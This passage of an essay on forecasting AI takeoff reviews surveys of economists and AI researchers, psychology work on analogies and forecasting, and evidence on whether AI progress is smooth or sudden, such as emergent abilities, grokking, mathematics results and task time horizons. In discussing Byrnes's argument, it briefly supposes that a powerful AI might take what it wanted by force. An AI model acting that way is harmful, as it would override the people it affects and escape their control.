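Karger and colleagues held the level of AI fixed and still found a lot of disagreement. But each scenario combines many abilities, so two people who both assume rapid progress may be imagining different AI systems. Karger and colleagues accept that this could make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about the economy, but they think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

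The forecasts for 2045–49 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may still disagree about AI in 2045, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy. This matters less for the 2025–29 forecasts, so they are stronger evidence against Cunningham. But the dispute about takeoff is mostly about later years and more powerful AI, and there Cunningham may well be right.

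### The reasons people gave

The survey also asked people to explain their forecasts. Economists who expected only modest growth from powerful AI most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and mentioned electrification, cars and personal computers. One economist expected little change by 2030 because "power plants and robots need to be built first."

Economists also expected trade wars, climate change, an aging population and lower immigration to offset some of AI's benefits. They expected shortages of energy, chips and data centers to slow AI down. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, adds that several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none has done so.

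Karger and colleagues found that the groups gave broadly similar main reasons for their forecasts. If people had reasoned mainly from their home disciplines, those reasons should have been very different. Superforecasters relied most heavily on past growth rates, a habit people often attribute to economists. AI policy professionals were the most likely to mention a possible investment bubble.

Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth were more likely to write about scientific breakthroughs. Some of them thought that GDP might stop being a useful measure or that the United States might no longer exist. A growth forecast is therefore an imperfect guide to someone's view of takeoff, because a person can expect AI to transform the world without expecting official statistics to show it.

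Karger and colleagues used language models to help sort the explanations, so their counts are approximate. Some people may also have chosen a number first and looked for reasons afterwards.

### Economists compared with computer scientists

The AI experts in the main survey were a mixture of company staff and policy researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, allows a better comparison of fields because it counts computer scientists separately. In February 2026 it asked a shorter version of the same questions, and Karger and colleagues report the median answers:

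| Question | 54 economists | 51 computer scientists | 126 AI industry and policy professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Growth in 2025–29, as they expect it | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2025–29, with rapid AI progress | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Growth in 2045–49, after rapid AI progress | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

The computer scientists thought rapid AI progress was slightly less likely than the economists did, but they expected it to have a much larger effect on growth. Each field was more cautious about its own subject, perhaps because people know more about the obstacles in the subject they study. An economist is more likely to know that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and a computer scientist may have seen many promising methods fail. But the difference over AI progress is small enough to be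 chance, and the computer scientists disagreed more among themselves about growth. The middle half of their growth forecasts for 2025–29 with rapid progress ran from 3.5% to 9.3%, compared with 2.8% to 4.8% for economists.

This is the clearest evidence that a forecaster's field matters, and the two fields differ on AI's effect on the economy. They have the same median growth forecast for 2045–49, 3.0%, when forecasters aren't assuming a particular level of AI progress.

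The panel's economists also gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the 10% given by economists in the main survey. The main survey started in October and the panel answered in February and early March, so some of the increase may reflect a change of mind about AI. The panel economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 was still 2.5%. Both surveys closed before AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, so their probabilities for rapid progress may already be out of date.

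Other large surveys are less useful for comparing fields. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but they were all AI researchers.

### Who expected a fast takeoff in 2012 and 2013

Growth forecasts measure opinions about takeoff only indirectly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about takeoff directly. They told people to assume that machines could already do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within 30.

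They sent the questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied:

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
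| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

Unlike the later surveys, this one asked people for their home discipline. The respondents included 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers, 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists, 10 people in mathematics or physics, 6 engineers from outside computer science and 3 biologists. Economics wasn't an option, so any economists would have had to choose "other", which nine people did.

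Müller and Bostrom reported the takeoff answers by group, not by discipline. The groups still provide some evidence about discipline, because the people at the general intelligence conferences and the most-cited authors both mostly did technical work on AI. Their shared technical background didn't lead them to the same forecast. They were the furthest apart on the 30-year question, with the general intelligence group at 90% and the most-cited authors at 50%. The philosophy conference, which attracted mostly theorists, fell between them.

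The general intelligence conferences attracted people who already thought that AI research should aim at human-level machines, which is a likely reason for their high estimate. Almost half of them also thought that copying a whole brain in software was among the most promising approaches, while none of the most-cited authors did. But across the survey, Müller and Bostrom found no meaningful link between the approaches people favored and the dates they predicted for human-level AI.

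Opinion within a field can also change while its members' training stays much the same. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. By 2013, the most-cited AI authors gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs by 2050. The questions and the people were different, but wording probably doesn't explain such a large difference in the answers.

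Some skeptics refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. None suggested that nonrespondents expected human-level AI much later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to rule that out.

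### Computer scientists who disagree with each other

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. Nearly all 25 did research on AI, but their opinions differed according to where they worked.

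Researchers at the companies mostly saw steady improvements to existing methods as a clear path to AI that could do AI research. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that transform a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do so.

All the researchers at the companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, while academics had often given it little thought. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

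The people interviewed offered several explanations. Company researchers have watched AI improve from the inside and have seen earlier objections fail. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and their colleagues reward criticism. Companies need investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. And people who strongly believe in the technology often leave universities to join the companies.

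This last explanation could account for the whole split without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a fifth of all computer scientists expect an intelligence explosion and are four times as likely as the rest to join an AI company. They would then make up half of the companies' researchers, and a survey would find a large difference between companies and universities.

The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. If access to the companies' unreleased work convinced people, former employees should mostly share the views of current ones, but the four former employees had mixed opinions. Skeptics may be more likely to leave, or the mix may be due to chance. Interviewing the same researchers before and after they changed jobs would be more informative.

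The pattern had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual, visible change. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they found 10 of their 25 participants through personal contacts or recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude helped sort the answers. The study is good evidence that people with similar training can disagree according to where they work, but it isn't good evidence of how common each view is.

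Employers could also explain part of the gap between economists and AI experts in the main survey, since many of the AI experts worked at AI companies. But they probably don't explain all of it, because the expert panel counted computer scientists separately from industry staff, and the computer scientists also forecast more growth from rapid AI progress than economists did.

### Does studying economics distort a forecast?

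The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economics courses make people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Byrnes means AI that could found a company, do research and learn new jobs on its own. On this view, economics training causes economists' skepticism in four ways.

Economists distinguish labor from capital and usually treat machines as capital, but an AGI could look for work, start businesses and adapt to new tasks, as workers do. Calling an AGI capital encourages people to imagine it as a better tool.

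The second is the habit of looking for an equilibrium, a price at which supply matches demand. When a population grows, the extra people still find work, because they also start businesses and find new things to do. When factories make more of a product, experience usually makes it cheaper. Byrnes points out that AGI would have both properties. More AGIs would find more work, and making more of them would lower their cost, which would lead people to make still more. The market would keep growing faster instead of settling at an equilibrium.

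Byrnes thinks economists rely too much on GDP, which might rise slowly while the world became unrecognizable. He also thinks studying economics leads people to expect trade that benefits both sides, and so to overlook the possibility that a powerful AI would take what it wanted by force.

Some economists agree. One economics professor said the argument described almost exactly what it was like to discuss AI with colleagues. Another thought colleagues understood the possible consequences less well than people with no economics training.

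Other replies objected that a market can match supply and demand at every moment while the quantity sold keeps growing, and that economists study growing economies all the time. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow the feedback. Several readers thought that economists simply don't expect AI to have such abilities soon, a view that is common throughout universities. Byrnes accepted that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes. He explained more generally that people treat AGI as a version of whatever they already study, so economists see it as automation, people who work on language models see it as today's language models, and military experts see it as a weapon.

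In the main survey, economists gave rapid progress nearly the same chance as AI experts did, and in the expert panel they gave it a slightly higher chance than computer scientists did. These results are evidence against the idea that economics training makes very powerful AI hard to imagine, because economists would then be expected to think it less likely than other people do.

If economists treat even very powerful AI as ordinary automation, they should predict smaller effects from the same level of AI than other forecasters do. The surveys support this. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's economists forecast growth of 3.0% in 2025–29, while its computer scientists forecast 5.0%.

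But forecasters don't need economics training to make a low forecast. In the same panel, superforecasters, who weren't chosen for their knowledge of economics, predicted growth of 3.4% in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress, below the economists' 4.0%. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* attributes economists' caution to their trust in the steady growth since the Second World War and their preference for simple models based on observable data, and good forecasters in any field may have similar habits.

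Training in economics isn't enough to produce a low forecast, since economists also built the models that allow an explosion. A difference between two fields' forecasts doesn't show which field is mistaken, and computer scientists may be overlooking obstacles that economists have good reason to expect. To show that the training itself distorts judgement, someone would have to ask students for forecasts before and after they study economics, then compare those forecasts with what happens.

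### Training, jobs and missing fields

The main survey can't separate a forecaster's home discipline from their current job. It classified people as economists if they had a doctorate in economics or a related field and worked as economists, but it classified AI experts by their job alone. An economist with a doctorate who worked at an AI company would count as an economist, but a physicist who did research there would count as an AI expert. Roberts, the physicist turned AI researcher, could have been among the AI experts.

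The people who answered may also be unusual. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. They paid $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, but the survey took eight hours, which few busy people can spare. The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those who didn't. Only two came from a group of well-known economists that included Nobel prize winners. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference to most results, but this adjustment can't correct for how interested people already were in AI.

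The shortage of physicists and biologists is harder to fix. Neither the main survey nor the expert panel reports them as separate groups. Müller and Bostrom's survey had only three biologists, so a single answer of 90% instead of 10% would have raised their average by 27 percentage points. Most of the evidence about what physicists and biologists think about takeoff comes from the few who chose to write about it, and they may be no more typical of their fields than attendees of the general intelligence conferences were of AI research.

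A better survey would need only about 50 people from each field. The answers to Müller and Bostrom's 30-year question had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If opinions varied that much again, a survey of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 20 points between two fields. It would also have to record what each person studied and where they work now, so that researchers could compare physicists at an AI company with computer scientists at the same company, and with physicists who stayed at universities.

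## Whether analogies change forecasts or only express them

A survey of this kind could show that physicists and economists forecast takeoff differently, but it couldn't show that their analogies are the reason. An economist might expect a slow takeoff because factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, or might expect it for other reasons and mention the motors only as an illustration. The analogy shaped the forecast if the economist would have predicted something different without knowing about the motors, rather than making the same prediction with another example.

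### Comparisons that experimenters supplied

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that irrelevant comparisons can change people's judgments. In one experiment, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. In another, 42 political science students recommended a response to an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past crises influenced their advice. Knowing football well didn't protect the coaches and sportswriters, but these samples are too small to show how large the effect is.

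Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same statistics. In the beast group, 74% chose tougher enforcement, compared with 56% in the virus group. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most students pointed to the statistics and only 3% to the metaphor.

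In a later experiment, people chose which aspect of the crime problem to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. It had no effect when it came in the last sentence. The metaphor seems to work by changing how people interpret what they read next. If analogies about AI work the same way, a comparison someone learns as a student should matter more than one they meet after years of studying AI.

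Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four similar experiments and found no such effect. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they recorded people's preferences before and after reading the report. Reading it made people favor enforcement more, whichever word it used. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 with "beast", 1.09 with "virus" and 1.10 with "problem".

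Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had rated one of the policies, neighborhood watch programs, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. Reclassifying it as social reform produced an effect of about 5 percentage points in both Steen's largest experiment and a new one. With the old classification, the combined data had shown an effect in the opposite direction, so the result depends heavily on how researchers classify a single policy.

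In a cleaner test with 521 people and only two policies to choose from, 61.0% of those who read about crime as a beast chose enforcement, compared with 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus. That 7.6-point gap is slightly smaller than its margin of error, about 8.5 points. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this test it was only about a third of that difference. Analogies probably can shift people's judgement, but a shift of a few points wouldn't explain why takeoff forecasts differ so much.

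### Comparisons that experts chose

People who forecast takeoff usually choose their own analogies. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. For example, when US officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied only on a similar site at Milford Haven in Britain. Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

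But thinking about past cases can also bring up information that people had ignored. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that was designing a school curriculum. Its members predicted that a proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar teams. The member recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, but hadn't used this knowledge when making the first prediction. The project took eight years.

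Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to make people use such knowledge. Experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. Someone else then takes the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, which they disguised so that experts wouldn't recognize them:

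| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| The rule applied to experts' analogies | 46% |
| The rule, for experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| The rule, for experts with two or more | 56% |

Forecasts based on one analogy were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on none, which is a reason for caution about forecasting takeoff from a single source case. But Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and experts who can think of several similar cases may know more.

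In 22 cases, experts listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them, so the analogies neither shaped nor expressed the forecast. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, while the rule would have got 45% right.

Later tests found smaller benefits from listing analogies alone. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict how many people would use two government programs, one of which subsidized laptops for students. Experts who listed analogies before forecasting were 8.4% more accurate than unaided experts, but they recalled only about one case each. A single group of five experts who shared their analogies improved accuracy by 54.4%. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, also found that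 analogies improved forecasts about a space mission whose identity was disguised, and that teamwork improved them further.

The procedure can't correct a biased list of cases. Gelman (2013) quotes a forecasting teacher who criticized Green and Armstrong's use of analogies to forecast the outcome of alarm about global warming. One of their cases was Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but they considered only the ban on the pesticide DDT that followed it. The teacher thought they had left out the book's larger, positive effect on public awareness.

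### A worked example

Suppose you want to know whether AI software will become a thousand times more efficient within ten years of AI taking over most AI research. You first choose features that should matter and score several past technologies on each, from 0 to 2. Only then do you look up how long each technology took to improve a thousandfold. The scores here are illustrative:

| Past case | Helps to build its successor | Needs ideas more than equipment | Investment grows fast | Total | Time to improve a thousandfold |
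|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, from 1972 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | about 20 years |
| Cost of reading a human genome, from 2001 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | about 8 years |
| Power of explosives, from 1940 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 years |
| Efficiency of steam engines, from 1712 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | never |

The first steam engines turned about half a percent of their fuel's energy into work, so even a perfect engine would be only about 200 times as efficient.

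Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast comes from the most similar case, which is chips, so the answer is no. Without chips, the most similar case is the genome, and the answer is yes. You could instead weight every case by its score. The two technologies that improved fast enough have 5 of the 12 points, or 42%. Their share rises to 71% without chips and falls to 22% without the genome. In the conflict study, using only the most similar case worked better than combining all of them, but doing so makes a forecast depend heavily on one choice.

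The starting dates also matter. If you counted from the invention of gunpowder instead of 1940, explosives would have taken about a thousand years. Knowing that chips took 20 years may also affect how similar to AI you think they are, so it is better to have one person score the cases and another look up the outcomes. Four cases are far too few to give a real probability. The exercise is useful because forecasters have to state which similarities matter, and critics can then dispute a particular score.

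### Forecasters with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts, mostly about politics and economics. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Political ideology and qualifications made no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. "Foxes", who combine many ideas and are less sure of themselves, did somewhat better than guessing, while "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to many subjects, did worse.

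Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when an outcome surprised them, they changed their beliefs by only 19% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes. If the evidence should have moved someone from 20% to 70%, a typical hedgehog would have stopped at about 30% and a fox at about 50%. Hedgehogs might move so little because they are defending a conclusion or because they sincerely interpret everything through one idea, and Tetlock's figures fit both explanations.

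In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs do especially badly on longer-term predictions, and that more knowledge makes them worse because they use it selectively. This is a reason to distrust a takeoff forecast that relies entirely on one framing from another field, even if the forecaster knows that field well. But Tetlock didn't assign people to think like foxes or hedgehogs, so hedgehogs may have done badly for some other reason.

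But foxes tended to find too many scenarios plausible. When Tetlock split the question of Canada's possible breakup into many detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 209% on average. Someone who considers every framing of takeoff in turn could make the same mistake and give the framings too much total probability. The hedgehogs' average forecast was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, and about as accurate as the foxes' average, because their extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. If the same is true of AI, averaging forecasts from several fields would be better than choosing the most persuasive specialist.

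### Vinding's two pictures of intelligence

The writer Magnus Vinding proposes that people's forecasts of takeoff may depend largely on which of two simple pictures they favor. In the first, individual thinking ability is by far the main limit on technological progress, so the economy could double in months or weeks once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking. In the second, progress depends on a civilization's whole collection of tools, and thinking is only one of many limits, so growth continues roughly on trend even after machines outthink people. Vinding finds the second picture more plausible.

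Vinding places Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom near the first picture, and Naam, Modis and Chollet near the second. Both groups include people from several fields, so the pictures might explain disagreements that home disciplines don't. They might also explain which analogies people choose. Someone who thinks brainpower is the main limit will probably find the comparison with chimpanzees convincing, while someone who sees many limits will probably prefer the dynamo. In that case, the analogy would express a belief they already held.

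But Vinding matched people to the pictures partly by what they had already predicted, so their fit is unsurprising. Vinding also says Hanson is hard to place, because he expects explosive growth but from many AI systems spread across the economy. And the pictures may come from analogies, since years of studying factories could teach an economist to look for bottlenecks. A fairer test would be to ask people how far human thinking limits technological progress, then see whether their answers predict their takeoff forecasts better than their home disciplines do.

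### How much of this applies to AI

Most of the people in the crime experiments spent about five minutes on the task and had no reputation at stake, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky had thought about their analogies for years. The participants also chose policies instead of estimating probabilities. Green and Armstrong's work on conflicts is closer to forecasting, but the experts chose from only three to six possible outcomes, and the researchers knew the answers. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so researchers cannot directly check whether structured analogies make forecasts of one more accurate.

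People are bad at recognizing what influenced them, and this finding is the one most likely to apply to AI. When economists cite electrification to explain a low growth forecast, as some did in the survey by Karger and colleagues, their explanation is weak evidence that the analogy led them to the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a survey question can shift forecasts of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years, even when its definition stays the same. For example, AI Impacts asks some researchers when the chance of such AI will reach 50%, and others how likely it is by a particular year. Someone with a settled forecast should give consistent answers to both. If many researchers don't have a settled forecast, a vivid analogy might also influence them, but the effect of question wording doesn't prove that analogies have a similar effect.

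### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether analogies change forecasts by assigning them at random. They would first ask economists, physicists, biologists and computer scientists for the chance that takeoff will last less than two years once it starts, and which past case they consider most similar to AI. Each person would then read either about one randomly chosen case, such as factory electrification, a nuclear chain reaction, human evolution or a self-improving program, or, in a control group, facts about AI without any analogy. The control group would also read a text because Steen and colleagues found that simply reading can change opinions. Everyone would give a new forecast immediately afterward and another a month later.

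If analogies change forecasts, people assigned to read about chain reactions should shift their forecasts more towards a faster takeoff than people assigned to read about electrification, whatever their field. If analogies only express forecasts, the assigned case should make little difference, and people should call it similar to AI mainly when it supports what they already believed.

The researchers could also test whether forecasts influence the choice of analogy. They would give another group new evidence about the speed of AI research, with no comparison in it, and ask again for the most similar past case. If people whose forecasts changed also switched to a case that suited the new forecast, they would be choosing analogies to fit their conclusions, though analogies could also influence forecasts.

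Recording forecasts beforehand would let the experiment use far fewer people. If forecasts had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and each person's two forecasts had a correlation of 0.8, each group would need about 77 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Without the earlier forecasts, each group would need about 190. Testing whether economists respond differently from biologists would take several times as many people.

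Experienced forecasters may already know all the cases, so even if their forecasts didn't change, the analogies could have shaped their opinions years earlier. The researchers should therefore include first-year graduate students, who have had less time to absorb the analogies common in their field.

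## Has AI progress been smooth or sudden?

Forecasters who compare AI to a uranium pile, freezing water or the gap between chimpanzees and people expect steady improvement to produce sudden jumps. If they are right, models should show little sign of an ability until their size or training passes some threshold, and extrapolating from earlier models should fail to predict the jump. Forecasters who extend trend lines expect each new model to land near the line through earlier ones, so extrapolation should be roughly accurate.

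The record of AI progress so far can't test everything implied by comparing AI takeoff to crossing a threshold. The comparison to critical mass is mainly about what happens once AI improves AI, which test scores don't measure.

Researchers also need a way to tell a jump from fast progress. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and it generally ignored jumps of less than ten years when it surveyed past technologies.

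### Abilities that seemed to emerge with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero until training used about 2 × 10^22 operations, then rose steeply. The accuracy of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but the rise took about five times as many operations. The paper lists dozens of such abilities and compares them to phase transitions, because nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' scores.

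A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method had produced most of the jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 70% it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The model's accuracy per digit rises in equal steps, but its score stays low and then rises sharply.

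"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that GPT-3's apparent jump in arithmetic ability became a smooth improvement when answers were scored by how far they were from the right one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities came from two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Choosing a harsh enough scoring method also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks.

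This was a strong argument against the claim that a jump in scores proves a jump in ability. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. But people often care most about the all-or-nothing score, because an accountant, for example, can't use a sum with one wrong digit.

Later researchers found that changing the scoring doesn't remove every threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On several tests, models of different sizes did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below about the same level, and this held even when the scoring gave partial credit.

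Such thresholds may be partly predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that giving models extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, they could use this to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training, in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. At the rate companies have scaled up training, this gives a useful warning of about a year or less.

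### Grokking

Networks can also improve suddenly during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, they showed a network half of a table of divisions and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, the network had nearly memorized the half it was shown but still failed on the other half, which it took almost a million steps to get right. Someone watching only the test score would have concluded long before then that the network had stopped learning.

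Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a similar network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network had learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to add two numbers by adding their angles. This mechanism developed gradually while the test score stayed flat. The score jumped only later, as training removed the memorized answers.

Grokking also depends on how the network is set up. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, physics researchers at MIT, produced grokking in image recognition by starting the network with unusually strong connections, and reduced it in arithmetic by starting with weaker ones. Grokking is good evidence that a network can improve abruptly, but weak evidence that leading AI models improve abruptly in overall ability.

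*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to reconcile the two framings. If a model learns each small skill abruptly, and learns the most commonly needed skills first, its average error can still fall along a smooth curve. In a model with 10,000 equally important skills, gaining one changes the total by only 0.01%. A forecaster could then predict the average error well without knowing which skill the model would learn next.

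### How steady improvement can solve many problems at once

The same thing can happen with hard problems. Suppose a model solves problems step by step, and one wrong step ruins the solution. At first it gets 8% of steps wrong, and its error rate halves every four months:

| Month | Steps it gets wrong | Number of steps it can complete half the time | 10-step problems solved, out of 100 | 100-step problems solved, out of 100 |
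|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8 | 43 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 17 | 66 | 2 |
| 8 | 2% | 34 | 82 | 13 |
| 12 | 1% | 69 | 90 | 37 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 138 | 95 | 61 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 277 | 98 | 78 |

The third column doubles every four months, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But between months 4 and 16, the number of 100-step problems the model solves rises from 2 to 61. Someone who followed only those problems would see almost no progress and then a rapid rise, even though the model improved steadily.

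Open problems in mathematics should show this effect especially strongly. People have already solved the easier ones, so a model slightly worse than the best mathematicians may solve none of those that remain. Once it is slightly better, it can also work on thousands of them at the same time.

### The mathematics record

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

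The rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months could be a leap or steady growth. If a model's odds of solving a problem had doubled about every six weeks, the score would have risen by the same amount, passing 59% halfway through. The first and last scores alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened. The test is now too easy to measure further progress.

Progress on open problems looks much more abrupt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in summer 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Before AI had much effect, progress on the long list of problems posed by Paul Erdős was slow. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", fewer than six a month, and some of those solutions were years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

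In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. In November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

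By AI Impacts' measure, this is a large discontinuity, because six months brought more than 34 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the discontinuity is in problems solved, and the table shows how steady improvement could cause such a jump.

Publication dates can also make progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October 2026, so a graph of results per day would show a spike even if the model had found them over many weeks. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it had results on roughly 9% of them. They also estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, the number of results depends heavily on how many problems a company decides to try.

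### The length of tasks AI can do

Open problems are a poor measure of gradual progress because models solved so few of them before 2025. METR's record is better because it includes tasks of many lengths and goes back to 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete about half the time. METR estimates this by giving each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

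The boundary between tasks a model can and can't do is blurred. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola like von Foerster's population curve. This favored a returns exponent p of 1 over a value well above 1.

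But the exponential has become steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of time horizons at 196 days over the whole record (3.6-fold growth a year) and 131 days since 2023 (7-fold). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), it had fallen to about 3.6 months (10-fold) by November 2026, when models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a week.

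The doubling time shrinks if p is above 1. It would also shrink if p stayed at 1 and companies found a better training method, which would raise the constant a once. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have been such a method, since it works well on tasks that a computer can check. Kremer's and Hanson's models of economic history differ in the same way, and a few years of AI data can't settle the question either.

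These trends depend on METR's estimates of how long each task takes people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

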